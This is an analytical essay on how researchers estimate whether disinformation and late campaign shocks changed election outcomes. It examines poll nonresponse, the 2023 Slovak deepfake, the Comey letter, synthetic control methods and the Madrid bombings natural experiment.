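In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) argue that the mix of poll respondents changed after the first presidential debate of 2012, which commentators agreed Barack Obama had lost to Mitt Romney. Obama led by 51 to 42 percent in Pew's September poll, and the two were tied at 46 percent in the poll that began the day after the debate. But the share of respondents who said they had voted for Obama in 2008 had also fallen, from 47 to 42 percent, and the share who recalled voting for his opponent, John McCain, had risen by 5 points. Either people had changed their account of how they voted in 2008, or the second sample contained more Republicans.

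Separate samples can't distinguish these explanations, so the researchers used a panel on the Xbox gaming platform. They analysed 83,283 people who had answered at least once before the debate. Most were young and 93 percent were men, so the raw figures could not be used to represent the electorate. To correct for this, they divided voters into thousands of small groups by age, sex, race, education and state. They estimated Obama's support in each group with a statistical model and weighted the groups by their share of the 2008 electorate.

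With these demographic corrections alone, Obama's support fell by 6 points in the four days after the debate, much as it had in the media polls. When the researchers also corrected for party, ideology and 2008 vote, all recorded before the debate, the drop shrank to between 2 and 3 points. Most of the apparent swing had come from Democrats who stopped answering.

Among the 12,425 people who answered in both the week before and the week after the debate, an estimated 3 percent changed their choice, mostly between a candidate and "other" or undecided. Only 0.5 percent went from Obama to Romney, and 0.2 percent went the other way. A separate panel run by the RAND research institute, which paid its members and got answers from about 80 percent of them, also showed a much smaller swing than Pew's polls.

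The remaining fall of 2 to 3 points in Obama's share of the two-party vote would still cut his lead by 4 to 6 points, although the study is sometimes cited as evidence that campaign events don't matter. Gelman and colleagues also acknowledge that people who stop answering polls might be less likely to vote. They consider this speculative, and by the third debate Democrats were answering as often as before.

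The same thing could happen after a fake recording. If it embarrasses a candidate's supporters so that fewer of them answer polls, the polls will exaggerate the damage. If it makes them angry and more eager to answer, polls may hide a real loss. Pollsters can check by asking how people voted last time, but ordinary polls rarely have a record of that answer from before the event.

### How far final polls usually miss

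When a fake appears in the last days of a campaign, there may be no time for another poll. Final polls are often wrong by several points without any such event, so a gap between them and the result does not show that the fake changed votes, though commentators often attribute the gap to it.

*Election Polling Errors across Time and Space* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2018) compared more than 30,000 national polls with the results of 351 elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. Averages of the polls from the last week of each campaign, where there were any, had a mean error of 2.1 points per party or candidate. The mean error was 2.3 points for parties with more than a fifth of the vote in elections up to 2014. The average error has hardly changed since the 1940s.

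Sampling accounts for only part of polling error. In the 16 countries where Jennings and Wlezien knew the sample sizes, random sampling alone would have produced an average error of 0.7 points, but the actual average was 1.8. The rest must come from problems such as nonresponse, poor predictions of turnout and voters changing their minds late. Averaging many polls doesn't remove any of these errors that the polls share.

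If polls overstate one large party by 2.3 points and understate another by 2.3 points, their estimate of the lead is off by 4.6 points. A gap of that size between the final polls and the result is therefore weak evidence that anything unusual happened after polling ended.

### Slovakia, 2023

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fake recording began to spread on the messaging app Telegram. In it Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with the journalist Monika Tódová how to rig the vote. Both quickly denied having the conversation. Šimečka's party then lost to Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Smer won 22.9 percent of the vote and Progressive Slovakia 18.0 percent, a margin of about 5 points, or 148,000 votes.

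Some journalists soon asked whether this was the first election that a deepfake had swung. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) answers yes in its subtitle, but the article says there is "no way to definitively gauge" the fake's influence. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, an academic essay, asserts that the recording played a key role but calls its own analysis speculative.

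The claim rests mainly on Šimečka's apparent lead. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, trace the speculation to pre-election polls and especially to the exit polls, which put his party ahead by roughly one to two points.

The exit polls can't support the claim. They questioned people who had already voted, two days after the recording appeared. Anyone it had persuaded to abandon Progressive Slovakia would have reported their new choice. The gap of six or seven points between the exit polls and the count must therefore come from errors in the exit polls. De Nadal and Jančárik suggest that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to cooperate with pollsters, and they cite an interview in which the head of the polling company Focus admitted a mistake.

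The pre-election polls are more relevant because they came before the recording, and they generally showed a close race between the two parties. A tie in the polls could become a 5-point deficit in the result if the polls were off by 2.5 points on each party, which is close to the average error that Jennings and Wlezien found for large parties. If Fico's supporters also avoided these polls, he may have been ahead all along. The Dial reports that 30 percent of voters were still undecided a week before the recording began to circulate. They could have moved towards Smer for many reasons, possibly including the recording.

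Nobody could have run a proper before-and-after comparison, because Slovak law bans campaigning and polling in the last 48 hours. Detecting an effect large enough to reverse the order of the two parties would not have required an enormous survey. For a change of 2.5 points in a party with about 20 percent of the vote, two separate polls would have needed about 4,000 people each. A panel would have needed between 400 and 1,400, depending on how many people changed their minds for any reason. A panel surveyed in mid-September could have been surveyed again after the election, though the result itself might have influenced the later answers.

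The size of the known audience is a rough check. In *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, Kőváry Sólymos (2023) traced the recording from the Telegram channel of Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, to the Facebook accounts of Peter Marček, a former member of parliament. It had about 13,000 views on Harabin's channel, more than 100,000 on Facebook and 30,000 from one Instagram post. As in Texas, sources differ on whether the Facebook figure counts views or people.

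For the recording to have put Smer ahead, about 74,000 people would have had to switch directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or twice as many Progressive Slovakia supporters would have had to stay at home or choose another party. Even if each of the roughly 143,000 known views came from a different voter, more than half of those voters would have had to switch between two parties with opposite views on Russia. It is therefore unlikely, but not impossible, that the recording decided which party came first. The recording also spread by chain email, on TikTok and in private groups, where nobody could count the audience.

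De Nadal and Jančárik offer several other reasons for Fico's victory. Pro-Kremlin websites and social media accounts had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010. After years of political infighting, only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election. Many felt a historical attachment to Russia, and energy problems and the arrival of refugees had weakened support for Ukraine.

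These conditions help explain why so many people were willing to vote for Fico, but they had existed for months or years, so they can't show that opinion didn't change in the last two days. They might have made the recording more persuasive, since more than half of Slovaks already believed claims about election manipulation. But Smer and another party had made possible fraud a theme of their campaigns, so voters who found the idea convincing may already have supported Fico. De Nadal and Jančárik don't estimate the recording's effect, and they warn against assuming that it was zero.

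Fico finished first but needed two smaller parties to form a coalition and become prime minister. The coalition held 79 of the 150 seats. A smaller shift than the one calculated here could therefore have mattered if it changed which parties entered parliament or how many seats each received.

### The Comey letter

On 28 October 2016, eleven days before the US presidential election, FBI director James Comey told Congress in a letter that the agency would review new evidence in its investigation of Hillary Clinton's emails. The letter was an official statement about a real review, not disinformation, but it is the best-studied late event in any recent election. Unlike the Slovak recording, it came early enough for pollsters to conduct many polls before the vote.

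Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, estimated that the Comey letter was worth at least one point to Donald Trump and possibly as many as four, according to The Conversation. In the Princeton Election Consortium's *The Comey effect*, the neuroscientist and poll analyst Sam Wang found a 4-point swing towards Trump after the letter. He estimated that about half of it lasted, which was enough to change the winner in Michigan, Pennsylvania, Florida and Wisconsin.

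A committee of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the professional body for US pollsters, averaged five national tracking polls for its *2016 Election Polling Report* (2017). It found that Clinton's lead had begun to shrink on 24 or 25 October, before the Comey letter. Since each day's figure included interviews from several previous days, the real decline may have started on 22 or 23 October. The letter came about halfway through the decline.

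The five polls also disagreed. In the ABC News/Washington Post poll, Clinton's lead fell sharply in late October and then recovered before election day. In the IBD/TIPP poll, it rose slightly in late October and shrank in November. Differential nonresponse would produce a steep fall followed by a quick recovery, but so would a real, brief change of mind among voters.

On 25 October, three days before the letter, the government announced that Obamacare health insurance premiums would rise by an average of 25 percent. Irizarry (2017) examined the polls in *Data on the Comey Effect* and concluded that this announcement had a larger effect than the letter, if either had one. Wang disagreed because opinion in his data did not move for several days after the announcement.

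To get daily figures, Wang assigned each poll's result to every day on which its interviews took place, found each day's median and shifted the whole series by three days. Some shift is reasonable, because a poll taken over several days blurs the timing of a change. But the two events were three days apart, so the size of the shift can determine which one seems to come just before the swing. The blog emptywheel (2016) criticised Wang's post for omitting the letter's date, and argued that there was too little data to compare the two effects.

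Estimates also depend on how large Clinton's lead was just before the letter. Many analysts had put it at about 6 points. Nate Cohn of the *New York Times*, in *A 2016 Review* (2017), looked at 16 national surveys that began on or after 23 October and finished before the letter. None showed her ahead by 6. Anyone who starts from 6 points will attribute some of the earlier decline to the letter.

AAPOR also ran a regression on all national polls from 1 September onwards, allowing for trends over time and differences in polling methods. It estimated that Clinton immediately lost about 2 points because of the letter but regained ground in the last days before the election. Overall, the committee judged the evidence for a meaningful effect "mixed at best". The political scientists Panagopoulos and Weinschenk also used national polls and found no sign of a large or lasting effect, but said their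 data could not rule out small effects in the closest states.

Whether the letter decided the election therefore depends largely on how long its effect lasted. Trump won Michigan by 0.2 points, Wisconsin by 0.8 and Pennsylvania by 1.2. If 2 points of Wang's swing remained on election day in all three states, Clinton would have won them, and the presidency, without the letter. If the effect had almost completely faded by then, as AAPOR's regression suggests it might have, she would probably have lost even without the letter.

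Polls are poorly suited to determining whether one disinformation event changed the result. A lasting change of 1.2 points in the margin is a change of 0.6 points in each candidate's share, and detecting it with two separate polls would take about 109,000 people in each poll. Analysts can pool many polls to reach that sample size, but pooling does not remove errors the polls share. It also produces a national estimate, while the question is about three states.

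Exit polls add some evidence of a late movement to Trump. In Wisconsin, 14 percent of voters reported deciding in the last week, and they favoured Trump by 59 to 30. In Florida, 11 percent did, and they favoured him by 55 to 38. AAPOR calculated that if these late deciders had split evenly, Clinton might have won both states. Winning both would have given her the presidency even without Michigan and Pennsylvania.

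Without the letter, late deciders would not necessarily have split evenly. Some were probably Republicans who disliked Trump but would have returned to their party anyway. AAPOR also mentions Democrats who stayed at home and Clinton's decision to campaign elsewhere. The exit polls recorded when voters decided, but not what led them to decide.

Pew's repeat interviews have a similar limitation. Clinton led by 6 points among respondents before the election and by 4 in the votes the same people later reported. Those who changed their answers favoured Trump by 16 points. In earlier elections, such people had split almost evenly or favoured one side by at most 7 points. But the group that favoured Trump had only 135 people, so sampling error alone is about 13 points either way. The first interviews took place in August and October, so some respondents may have changed their minds well before the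 letter. Others may have supported Trump all along and admitted it only after he won.

### The hacked emails

The Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole in 2016 were largely genuine, so their release was part of an influence operation but not strictly a disinformation event. The best-known argument that they affected the election is in *Cyberwar* (2018) by Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication at the University of Pennsylvania.

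Jamieson argues that the emails influenced voters mainly through the news. Reporters covered them heavily in October, and debate moderators based questions to Clinton on them, including one about whether a politician may hold different positions in public and in private. In survey data Jamieson cites, people who had watched the later debates were more likely to think that Clinton said one thing in public and another in private, and people who thought this were less likely to vote for her. From this and earlier research on persuasion, Jamieson concludes that the Russian operation probably helped Trump enough to decide a very close election, though she does not claim to have proved it.

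The evidence for the first step is strong, because the coverage and the debate questions are on record. The evidence for the later steps may be confounded. People who watch debates differ from people who don't, and someone who already dislikes Clinton may be readier to believe that she is two-faced. Even a real effect on her image might not have changed many votes, since most of the people who accepted the criticism may already have planned to vote for Trump.

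Polls offer little help in checking the conclusion. WikiLeaks published the first emails of Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, on 7 October, the same day that a recording emerged of Trump boasting about groping women. Any change in the polls that week reflects both stories and the second debate two days later. The emails could have softened the damage to Trump even if the polls moved against him. WikiLeaks then released more emails throughout the month, so no single date separates voters polled before the releases from those polled after. AAPOR's committee set aside Russian interference for this reason, saying it was unclear how to measure the effect of such a continuing story "with polling data alone".

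## Synthetic controls and why elections rarely suit them

National polls can show that opinion moved after the Comey letter, but not how it would have moved without the letter. Researchers use the synthetic control method to try to estimate what would have happened in a place without a given event. Their estimate is a weighted average of places that the event did not affect, whose combined past closely matches that of the affected place.

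Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in *The Economic Costs of Conflict* (2003), a study of what terrorism had cost the Basque Country. No single Spanish region was similar enough to serve as a comparison, so they used a combination of two. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller developed the method further in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010) and applied it to a tobacco control law that California passed in 1988.

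### Building the comparison

Researchers first choose a pool of comparison places, excluding any that experienced something similar to the event. Abadie and colleagues started with the other 49 states and removed 11 that had introduced large tobacco control programmes or steep cigarette taxes, which left 38.

They then calculate how much each place should count. Number the affected place 1 and the $J$ comparison places 2 to $J+1$. Let $X_{hj}$ be the value of characteristic $h$ in place $j$ before the event. The characteristics usually include earlier values of the outcome (cigarette sales, in this case) and other things that help predict it, such as cigarette prices. The chosen weights $w_j$ are those that minimise

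$$\sum_{h} v_h \left( X_{h1} - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j X_{hj} \right)^2 \quad \text{with } w_j \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j = 1 .$$

The constant $v_h$ sets how much it matters to match characteristic $h$. Researchers often choose these constants by checking which values would have given the best predictions in the years before the event.

The two restrictions on the weights keep the result within the range of real places. An ordinary regression also produces a weighted combination, but some of its weights may be negative. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie 2021) gives an example from a study of how German reunification affected the West German economy. A regression gave Greece a weight of −0.09, so a richer Greece would have lowered the estimate for West Germany. The synthetic control was a weighted average of five countries, all with positive weights, and Austria had the largest.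 Readers who know those countries can judge whether the mixture is reasonable.

Synthetic California was about 33 percent Utah, 23 percent Nevada, 20 percent Montana, 16 percent Colorado and 7 percent Connecticut. The other 33 states had no weight.

The estimated effect at any later date $t$ is the gap between the affected place and the weighted average:

$$\hat{\tau}_{1t} = Y_{1t} - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j Y_{jt} ,$$

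where $Y_{jt}$ is the outcome in place $j$. Cigarette sales in California and in its synthetic counterpart stayed close together from 1970 to 1988, then separated. By 2000, annual sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower.

### A worked example

Suppose a fake recording of a party leader circulates in one region just before an election but does not reach regions A, B and C. The table gives the party's percentage of the vote in that election and the three before it.

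| Election | A | B | C | Affected region | Synthetic region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 41.5 | 41.0 |
| 2 | 47 | 50 | 35 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| 3 | 42 | 35 | 40 | 40.0 | 39.5 |
| 4 (after the recording) | 44 | 50 | 40 | 43.0 | 45.0 |

If the first three elections count equally, the best weights are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. For the first election they give

$$0.5 \times 40 + 0.3 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 30 = 41.0 ,$$

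which is half a point below the real result. The other two earlier elections are also off by half a point, and no other permitted weights fit the three results better overall. For the fourth election, the same weights give

$$0.5 \times 44 + 0.3 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 40 = 45.0 .$$

The party actually won 43.0 percent, so the estimated effect of the recording is a loss of 2 points.

### The placebo test

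A gap of 2 points would mean little if the method often produced gaps that large in places where nothing had happened. To check whether it does, researchers repeat the procedure for regions A, B and C in turn, each time pretending that the event happened there and putting the region that was actually affected into the comparison pool.

The raw gaps can mislead because some places are hard to match. Region B has a placebo gap of 7 points in the fourth election, much larger than the affected region's 2. But its synthetic version was already off by more than 6 points in the earlier elections. Abadie and colleagues therefore compare the size of each place's gap after the event with its size before. In the form that Abadie later gave, the ratio is

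$$r_j = \frac{R_j(\text{after})}{R_j(\text{before})} ,$$

where $R_j$ is the square root of the average squared gap in that period. The affected region's ratio is 2.0/0.5 = 4. The ratios for A, B and C are 0.5, 1.1 and 0.3.

The p-value is the share of all places, including the affected one, with a ratio at least as large as the affected place's:

$$p = \frac{1}{J+1} \sum_{j=1}^{J+1} \mathbf{1}(r_j \ge r_1) .$$

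The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The affected place always satisfies the condition, so the sum is at least 1 and the smallest possible p-value is $1/(J+1)$. With three comparison regions, even the most extreme result gives a p-value of 0.25. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 comparison places. With exactly 19, a single placebo with a larger ratio would raise the p-value to 0.10.

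California passed this test. Its average squared gap was about 130 times larger after the law than before, and none of the 38 comparison states had such a high ratio, so the p-value was 1/39, or 0.026. California's gap was also larger than that of any of the 19 comparison states that could be matched almost as well as California, which gave a p-value of exactly 0.05.

These p-values would be true probabilities only if the event's location had been random, but people who run influence operations choose their targets. If they pick a race because it has unexpectedly become close, the result may depart from its past pattern even if their material has no effect.

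### The cost of the Brexit vote

Born, Müller and colleagues (2019), in *The costs of economic nationalism*, used a synthetic control to study a single political event, the United Kingdom's June 2016 vote to leave the European Union. They estimated that the vote had reduced British output by 1.7 to 2.5 percent by the end of 2018. The economy was still growing, so researchers could not have detected the loss from British figures alone.

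This study treated the vote as the cause and economic output as the outcome, which suits the method well. Governments publish output figures every quarter, so the study had a long record from before the referendum and ten observations from after it. Other rich countries publish comparable figures and did not vote to leave. The result was also a surprise, so businesses had not fully adjusted to it in advance.

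The estimate still depends on assumptions. If the vote also hurt Britain's trading partners, and some of them were part of the synthetic Britain, the true loss was larger than the estimate. The gap would also include the effect of any other shock that hit only Britain during those ten quarters. Born and colleagues used a second statistical model to attribute much of the loss to lower expectations of growth, which is consistent with the loss appearing before Britain left the EU.

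### Explaining the vote itself

Now suppose researchers want to know whether a piece of campaign material caused Britain to vote Leave. The outcome is now the share of people who voted Leave, instead of a quarterly economic series. Britain had held only one earlier referendum on membership, in 1975, when about two thirds voted to stay. No other country was voting on whether to leave the EU in June 2016. The researchers would therefore have one earlier result, 41 years old, and no comparison places.

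Abadie sets out the conditions under which synthetic controls are reliable. Ordinary elections also fail to meet several of them.

#### Too few earlier results

Abadie explains the need for a long record with a model of what would happen in each place without the event. Leaving out measured characteristics, it is

$$Y_{jt}(0) = \delta_t + \lambda_t \mu_j + \varepsilon_{jt} .$$

$\delta_t$ stands for changes that affect every place equally, such as a national swing. $\mu_j$ stands for unmeasured traits of a place, such as how strongly its voters identify with a party, and $\lambda_t$ for how much those traits matter at time $t$. The last term, $\varepsilon_{jt}$, covers one-off local disturbances.

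A good synthetic control has to match $\mu_j$, which nobody can observe. A combination that tracks the affected place over many periods probably matches it. Over only three or four elections, a combination may fit just because the local disturbances happened to line up, and may then predict the next result badly. The worked example matches only three elections, and does so by adjusting two weights (the third follows because they must sum to one), so its close fit is weak evidence that it matches $\mu_j$.

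The California study had 19 annual figures from before the law. Getting as many data points from presidential elections before 2016 requires going back to 1940, when the South voted solidly Democratic. A longer record helps only if the places stay roughly the same throughout, and American states have not. Abadie suggests giving more weight to recent data when such changes are likely, but this reduces the benefit of a longer record.

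The record after the event is even shorter. California's law remained in force, and its estimated effect grew over 12 years. An election produces one result, and if that result is unusual, later data can't show whether the difference would have persisted. By the next election, the candidates and issues will usually have changed.

#### No unaffected region

The comparison places must be unaffected by the event, but a fake that goes viral nationally can reach all of them. Let $\tau_j$ be the event's true effect in place $j$. Even if the synthetic control matches perfectly, the gap estimates

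$$\tau_1 - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j \tau_j .$$

If a scandal lowers a party's vote share by 3 points everywhere, the party's share in the synthetic region also falls by 3 points and the estimated effect is zero. If the scandal lowers the share by 3 points in one region and 2 elsewhere, the estimated effect in that region is a loss of 1 point.

Slovakia's fake recording was in the national language, concerned a national party leader and spread on several platforms, so researchers could not safely treat any Slovak district as unaffected. If they used less-exposed districts for comparison, they would be estimating the effect of additional exposure, not the recording's total effect.

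#### Different contests abroad

Foreign voters may never have heard the recording, but they could not vote for Progressive Slovakia, the party it attacked. A researcher could combine the results of liberal, pro-European parties in other countries, but those parties faced different rivals on different dates and under different electoral rules. Progressive Slovakia was founded in 2017 and had fought only one earlier parliamentary election, in alliance with another party. A close match over so few elections would not make the foreign parties good predictors of a Slovak result.

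Even within one country, the affected place may be too unusual to match. In the California study, New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales of any comparison state in every year before the law, so no average of the others could reproduce its record. The same problem arises when the affected region is a party's strongest or weakest. Researchers can sometimes match changes in the vote instead of its level, but this doubles the variance from local disturbances if those are independent from one election to the next.

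#### Polls as a substitute

Polls are more frequent than elections, so researchers could build the synthetic control from weekly polling averages. The record would be longer but much less accurate. Random polling errors make it easier to find a combination that fits the past by chance. Final polls also miss by about 2 points per party even without a late shock.

Abadie warns that researchers can't detect an effect no larger than the outcome's usual fluctuations. This is a serious problem when an event might have moved half a percent of voters. He recommends removing some of the noise before fitting the weights, but smoothing a poll series over several weeks could also remove a real change that lasted only a few days.

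#### Other events in the same days

On 16 June 2016, a week before the Brexit referendum, the UK Independence Party unveiled a poster showing a long line of refugees under the words "Breaking Point". Politicians on both sides criticised it as misleading. Hours later, a far-right extremist murdered Jo Cox, a Labour MP who supported staying in the EU, and both campaigns suspended their activities. Even with perfect daily data and a perfect synthetic Britain, researchers could not separate the poster's effect from the murder's, because the gap between the real and synthetic Britain would include both.

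A synthetic control could have badly misjudged the effect of the Talarico video in Texas. The video concerned one Senate candidate, so races in other states are plausible comparisons, although it could have influenced some voters there too. But Texas moved almost 26 points towards the Democrats between the 2024 presidential race and the 2026 Senate race. Unless the comparison states moved as far, a synthetic Texas built from past results would have predicted a much worse result for Talarico than he got. Researchers who attributed the gap to the video would have concluded that a false accusation of sexual assault had helped him greatly.

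Disinformation does usually meet one of Abadie's conditions, that people should not react before the event, because it takes voters by surprise.

### What the newer variants can fix

Statisticians have developed many versions of the method, and three of them ease particular difficulties with elections.

Augmented synthetic control, which Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein introduced in 2021, helps when the affected place is hard to match. The researcher adds a statistical model, $\hat{m}$, that predicts the outcome from a place's earlier characteristics. The estimate of what would have happened without the event becomes

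$$\sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j Y_{jt} + \left( \hat{m}(X_1) - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j \hat{m}(X_j) \right) .$$

The first term is the usual weighted average. The part in brackets corrects for the remaining differences between the affected place and its synthetic version. The correction is zero if the match is perfect and the model is linear. A poor match makes the estimate rely more on the model, which may have to extrapolate beyond the data from the comparison places.

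Bayesian structural time series are useful when there are few comparison places. Researchers at Google popularised them in 2015 for measuring the effects of advertising campaigns. The model forecasts the affected series from its own trend, its seasonal pattern and other series that moved with it before the event, and gives a range of probable values instead of a single line. *A Bayesian Alternative to Synthetic Control for Comparative Case Studies*, by Pang, Liu and Xu, also produces probability ranges, but its model uses many places. A forecast of daily polls could work with only one or two related series, but it needs a long record, and the event must not affect those series.

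Conformal inference can give a small p-value without 19 comparison places. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2021) compare the gap after the event with gaps at other dates in the same place, rather than with placebo gaps elsewhere. When the test shifts the whole sequence of gaps in time, the smallest possible p-value is $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of periods. Twenty periods are enough to reach 0.05, provided that the gaps would have behaved similarly throughout without the event. Collecting twenty periods of monthly data takes less than two years, but twenty presidential elections span 76 years.

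None of these variants can create an unaffected region or separate two events on the same day. Having so many also means that an analyst in a dispute over an election could try several and report the one that gives the preferred answer. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) warns that a close match before the event doesn't show which variant is best. It also reports that researchers have used synthetic controls thousands of times but have seldom tested how the different variants perform on short records.

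Researchers calculate the weights without data from after the event, which offers some protection. So they could publish their comparison places, weights and chosen variant after a fake appears but before vote counting begins.

### Events confined to one place

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used a synthetic control to estimate how a disinformation event affected an election result. The method would be most useful for an event that reached one part of a country while the rest voted in the same contest on the same day. The unaffected districts or counties could then provide many comparisons, and detailed results from earlier elections would show whether the synthetic control closely matched the affected area.

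Thompson's *Do Citizens Vote Against Incumbents Who Permit Local Immigration?* (2022) used this kind of design to study an event that was not disinformation, the 1980 Mariel boatlift, in which about 125,000 Cubans fled to South Florida. Thompson built a synthetic Miami from county results to study how the boatlift affected Miami's presidential vote. Miami moved sharply towards the Republicans, but Ronald Reagan was also gaining votes across the country, so the local swing alone could not show the boatlift's effect.

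A fake telephone campaign in New Hampshire shows how hard it can be to build a synthetic control for an election. In January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in an imitation of Joe Biden's voice telling them not to vote. The calls had a clear date and were confined to one state, which suits the method, but no combination of other states would be a convincing match. Other states held their primaries on different days, and Biden was not on New Hampshire's ballot, so his supporters had to write in his name. Towns within New Hampshire would be a better comparison, if phone records showed which of them had received few or no calls.

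Language can also limit an event's reach. A fake recording in Hungarian might circulate among the Hungarian-speaking minority in southern Slovakia and hardly anywhere else. All districts would have the same parties on the ballot, but the Hungarian-speaking ones have their own parties and voting habits, so Slovak-speaking districts might never have matched them. The same problem could arise with a local broadcaster or a regional app, since audiences that use different media often vote differently.

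The method becomes more precise when an event affects many places but leaves many others unaffected. Xu (2017) extended it to such cases and applied the new version to laws that let Americans register on election day. Lal and Thompson (2024), in *Did private election administration funding advantage Democrats in 2020?*, used a related version to test critics' allegation that private grants helped Joe Biden win. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan had donated the money, about $350 million, to help local officials run the election.

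A simple comparison of counties with and without grants would have supported the critics, because Democratic counties were much more likely to apply. Comparing each county with its own past would still have exaggerated the effect, because Democrats were already doing relatively better in the counties that later received grants. Lal and Thompson used results from 2,594 counties in the eight presidential elections from 1992 to 2020. They weighted the counties without grants so that their combined voting history ran parallel to that of the counties with grants. They also gave more weight to the earlier elections that best predicted 2020.

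In their preferred estimate, a grant raised the Democratic share of the vote by 0.03 percentage points, and they could reject an increase of more than 0.25 points. As a placebo test, they pretended that the grants had arrived in 2016, and found no significant effect. They concluded that the grants probably had too little influence to have changed the winner.

This conclusion depends on a precise estimate, as a rough calculation shows. An increase of 0.25 points in Biden's share adds about 0.5 points to his margin. If every county had received that increase, removing it would have cost him Georgia (won by 0.24 points) and Arizona (0.31). He would have kept Wisconsin (0.63) and the presidency, with 279 electoral votes. Across all of Lal and Thompson's specifications, however, the highest upper limit was 0.58 points. On the same extreme assumption, removing an increase that large would also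 have cost him Wisconsin and left the electoral college tied at 269 each. Their separate analysis of Wisconsin municipalities makes this less likely, because it also found no substantial effect.

Comparing counties can't detect effects that all of them share. If news of the donations angered Republicans equally in counties with and without grants, the extra Republican votes would cancel out of the comparison. The same problem would arise if a fake began in one county and then became national news. The gap between that county and its synthetic version would measure only the additional effect of being where the story started.

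## Natural experiments in timing and place

In a natural experiment, researchers compare groups that chance has already created, whereas with synthetic controls they have to build a comparison from places that resemble the affected one. A ballot posted a week early, a public holiday in another country or a hill that blocks a television signal can determine who is exposed, for reasons that have little to do with how those people vote.

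Such an accident can replace randomisation under three conditions. It must have changed exposure by a measurable amount. The people on either side of it must have been alike, or at least changing in the same way, in everything else that affects votes. And it must have affected votes only through the exposure, a condition that economists call the exclusion restriction. If all three hold, dividing the difference in votes by the difference in exposure gives the effect of exposure itself:

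$$\text{effect} = \frac{\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_0}{\bar{E}_1 - \bar{E}_0} .$$

$\bar{Y}$ is the average outcome, $\bar{E}$ is average exposure, and the subscripts mark the groups with more exposure (1) and less (0). Suppose that in towns with a clear signal, a party's vote share is 2 percentage points higher and the share of people who watch the channel is 20 percentage points higher. Each 100 extra viewers then account for 10 extra votes. Economists call the numerator the reduced form. They can interpret it as the effect of the accident, rather than of the exposure, without the exclusion restriction.

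Researchers can fully check only the first condition. They can make the other two more or less believable, and most disputes about natural experiments concern one of those two.

### Ballots cast before the Madrid bombings

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Three days later the governing conservatives, the Popular Party, lost a general election that most polls had expected them to win. The Socialists took 42.6 percent of the vote and the Popular Party 37.7 percent. The bombing was not a disinformation event, but people asked afterwards whether it had changed the result, as they do about a fake recording. One of the answers comes from an unusually direct method.

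Post-election surveys had not settled the matter. According to Montalvo (2011), in *Voting after the Bombings*, studies based on them reached contradictory conclusions. José Montalvo, an economist at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, instead used a group of people whom the bombs could not have influenced because they had already voted. Spaniards living abroad vote earlier than those at home, and Spain counts their ballots separately. (It mixes postal votes from within the country into the ordinary ballot boxes, so nobody can use those.)

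Voters abroad differ from voters at home, so comparing the two groups in 2004 alone would be badly confounded. Difference-in-differences instead compares how much each group's vote changed since the previous election. In the table, the national percentages are real and those for voters abroad are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | 2000 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular Party, Spain | 44.5 | 37.7 | −6.8 |
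| Popular Party, voters abroad (invented) | 40.0 | 39.0 | −1.0 |
| Socialists, Spain | 34.2 | 42.6 | +8.4 |
| Socialists, voters abroad (invented) | 38.0 | 41.0 | +3.0 |

Without the bombings, the Popular Party would have lost 1 point at home if voters there had moved as voters abroad did. It lost 6.8, so the estimated effect of the bombings on its share is −5.8 points. The Socialists gained 8.4 points at home and 3.0 abroad, so the estimated effect on their share is +5.4 points. Subtracting these effects from the actual result puts the Popular Party ahead by 43.5% to 37.2%.

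Montalvo's own estimates were close to that. Montalvo estimated that without the attack, the Popular Party would have won between 42 and 45 percent and the Socialists about 37, keeping the government in office. The Socialists actually finished 4.9 points ahead. By these estimates, they would otherwise have trailed by 5 to 8 points, so the net effect on the margin was roughly 10 to 13 points, far more than the 4.9 needed to change the result.

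The result depends on the assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the bombings, and there are reasons to doubt it. Between 2000 and 2004, people in Spain lived through a general strike, a large oil spill on the Galician coast and huge demonstrations against the government's support for the Iraq war. Emigrants in Buenos Aires or Geneva heard about these events from a distance. They also voted before the last days of the campaign, so the estimated effect of the bombs would include any swing to the Socialists that was already under way before 11 March.

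Such a drift would overturn the conclusion only if, for reasons unrelated to the attack, the Socialists had gained at least 5 points more on the Popular Party at home than abroad. That is a large difference, but parties' leads often change by more than that between elections. Repeating the calculation for earlier pairs of elections, when there was no attack, would help show how plausible it is. If voters at home and abroad had usually moved within a point or two of each other, a 5-point drift in 2004 would be hard to believe. Most polls taken before the attack had the Popular Party ahead, which gives the conclusion some independent support, though the leads were often no larger than the usual polling error. Any emigrants who posted their ballots after 11 March belong with the affected group, and counting them as unaffected would make the estimate smaller than the true effect.

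Montalvo's estimate combines the effects of the attack, the government's account of it and the anger at that account. In the three days before the vote, ministers kept blaming the Basque separatist group ETA while the evidence increasingly pointed to Islamist militants, and crowds gathered outside the Popular Party's offices to accuse it of hiding the truth. The estimate cannot isolate the effect of the government's account, the part that most resembles disinformation, so it cannot show whether a more candid government would have stayed in power.

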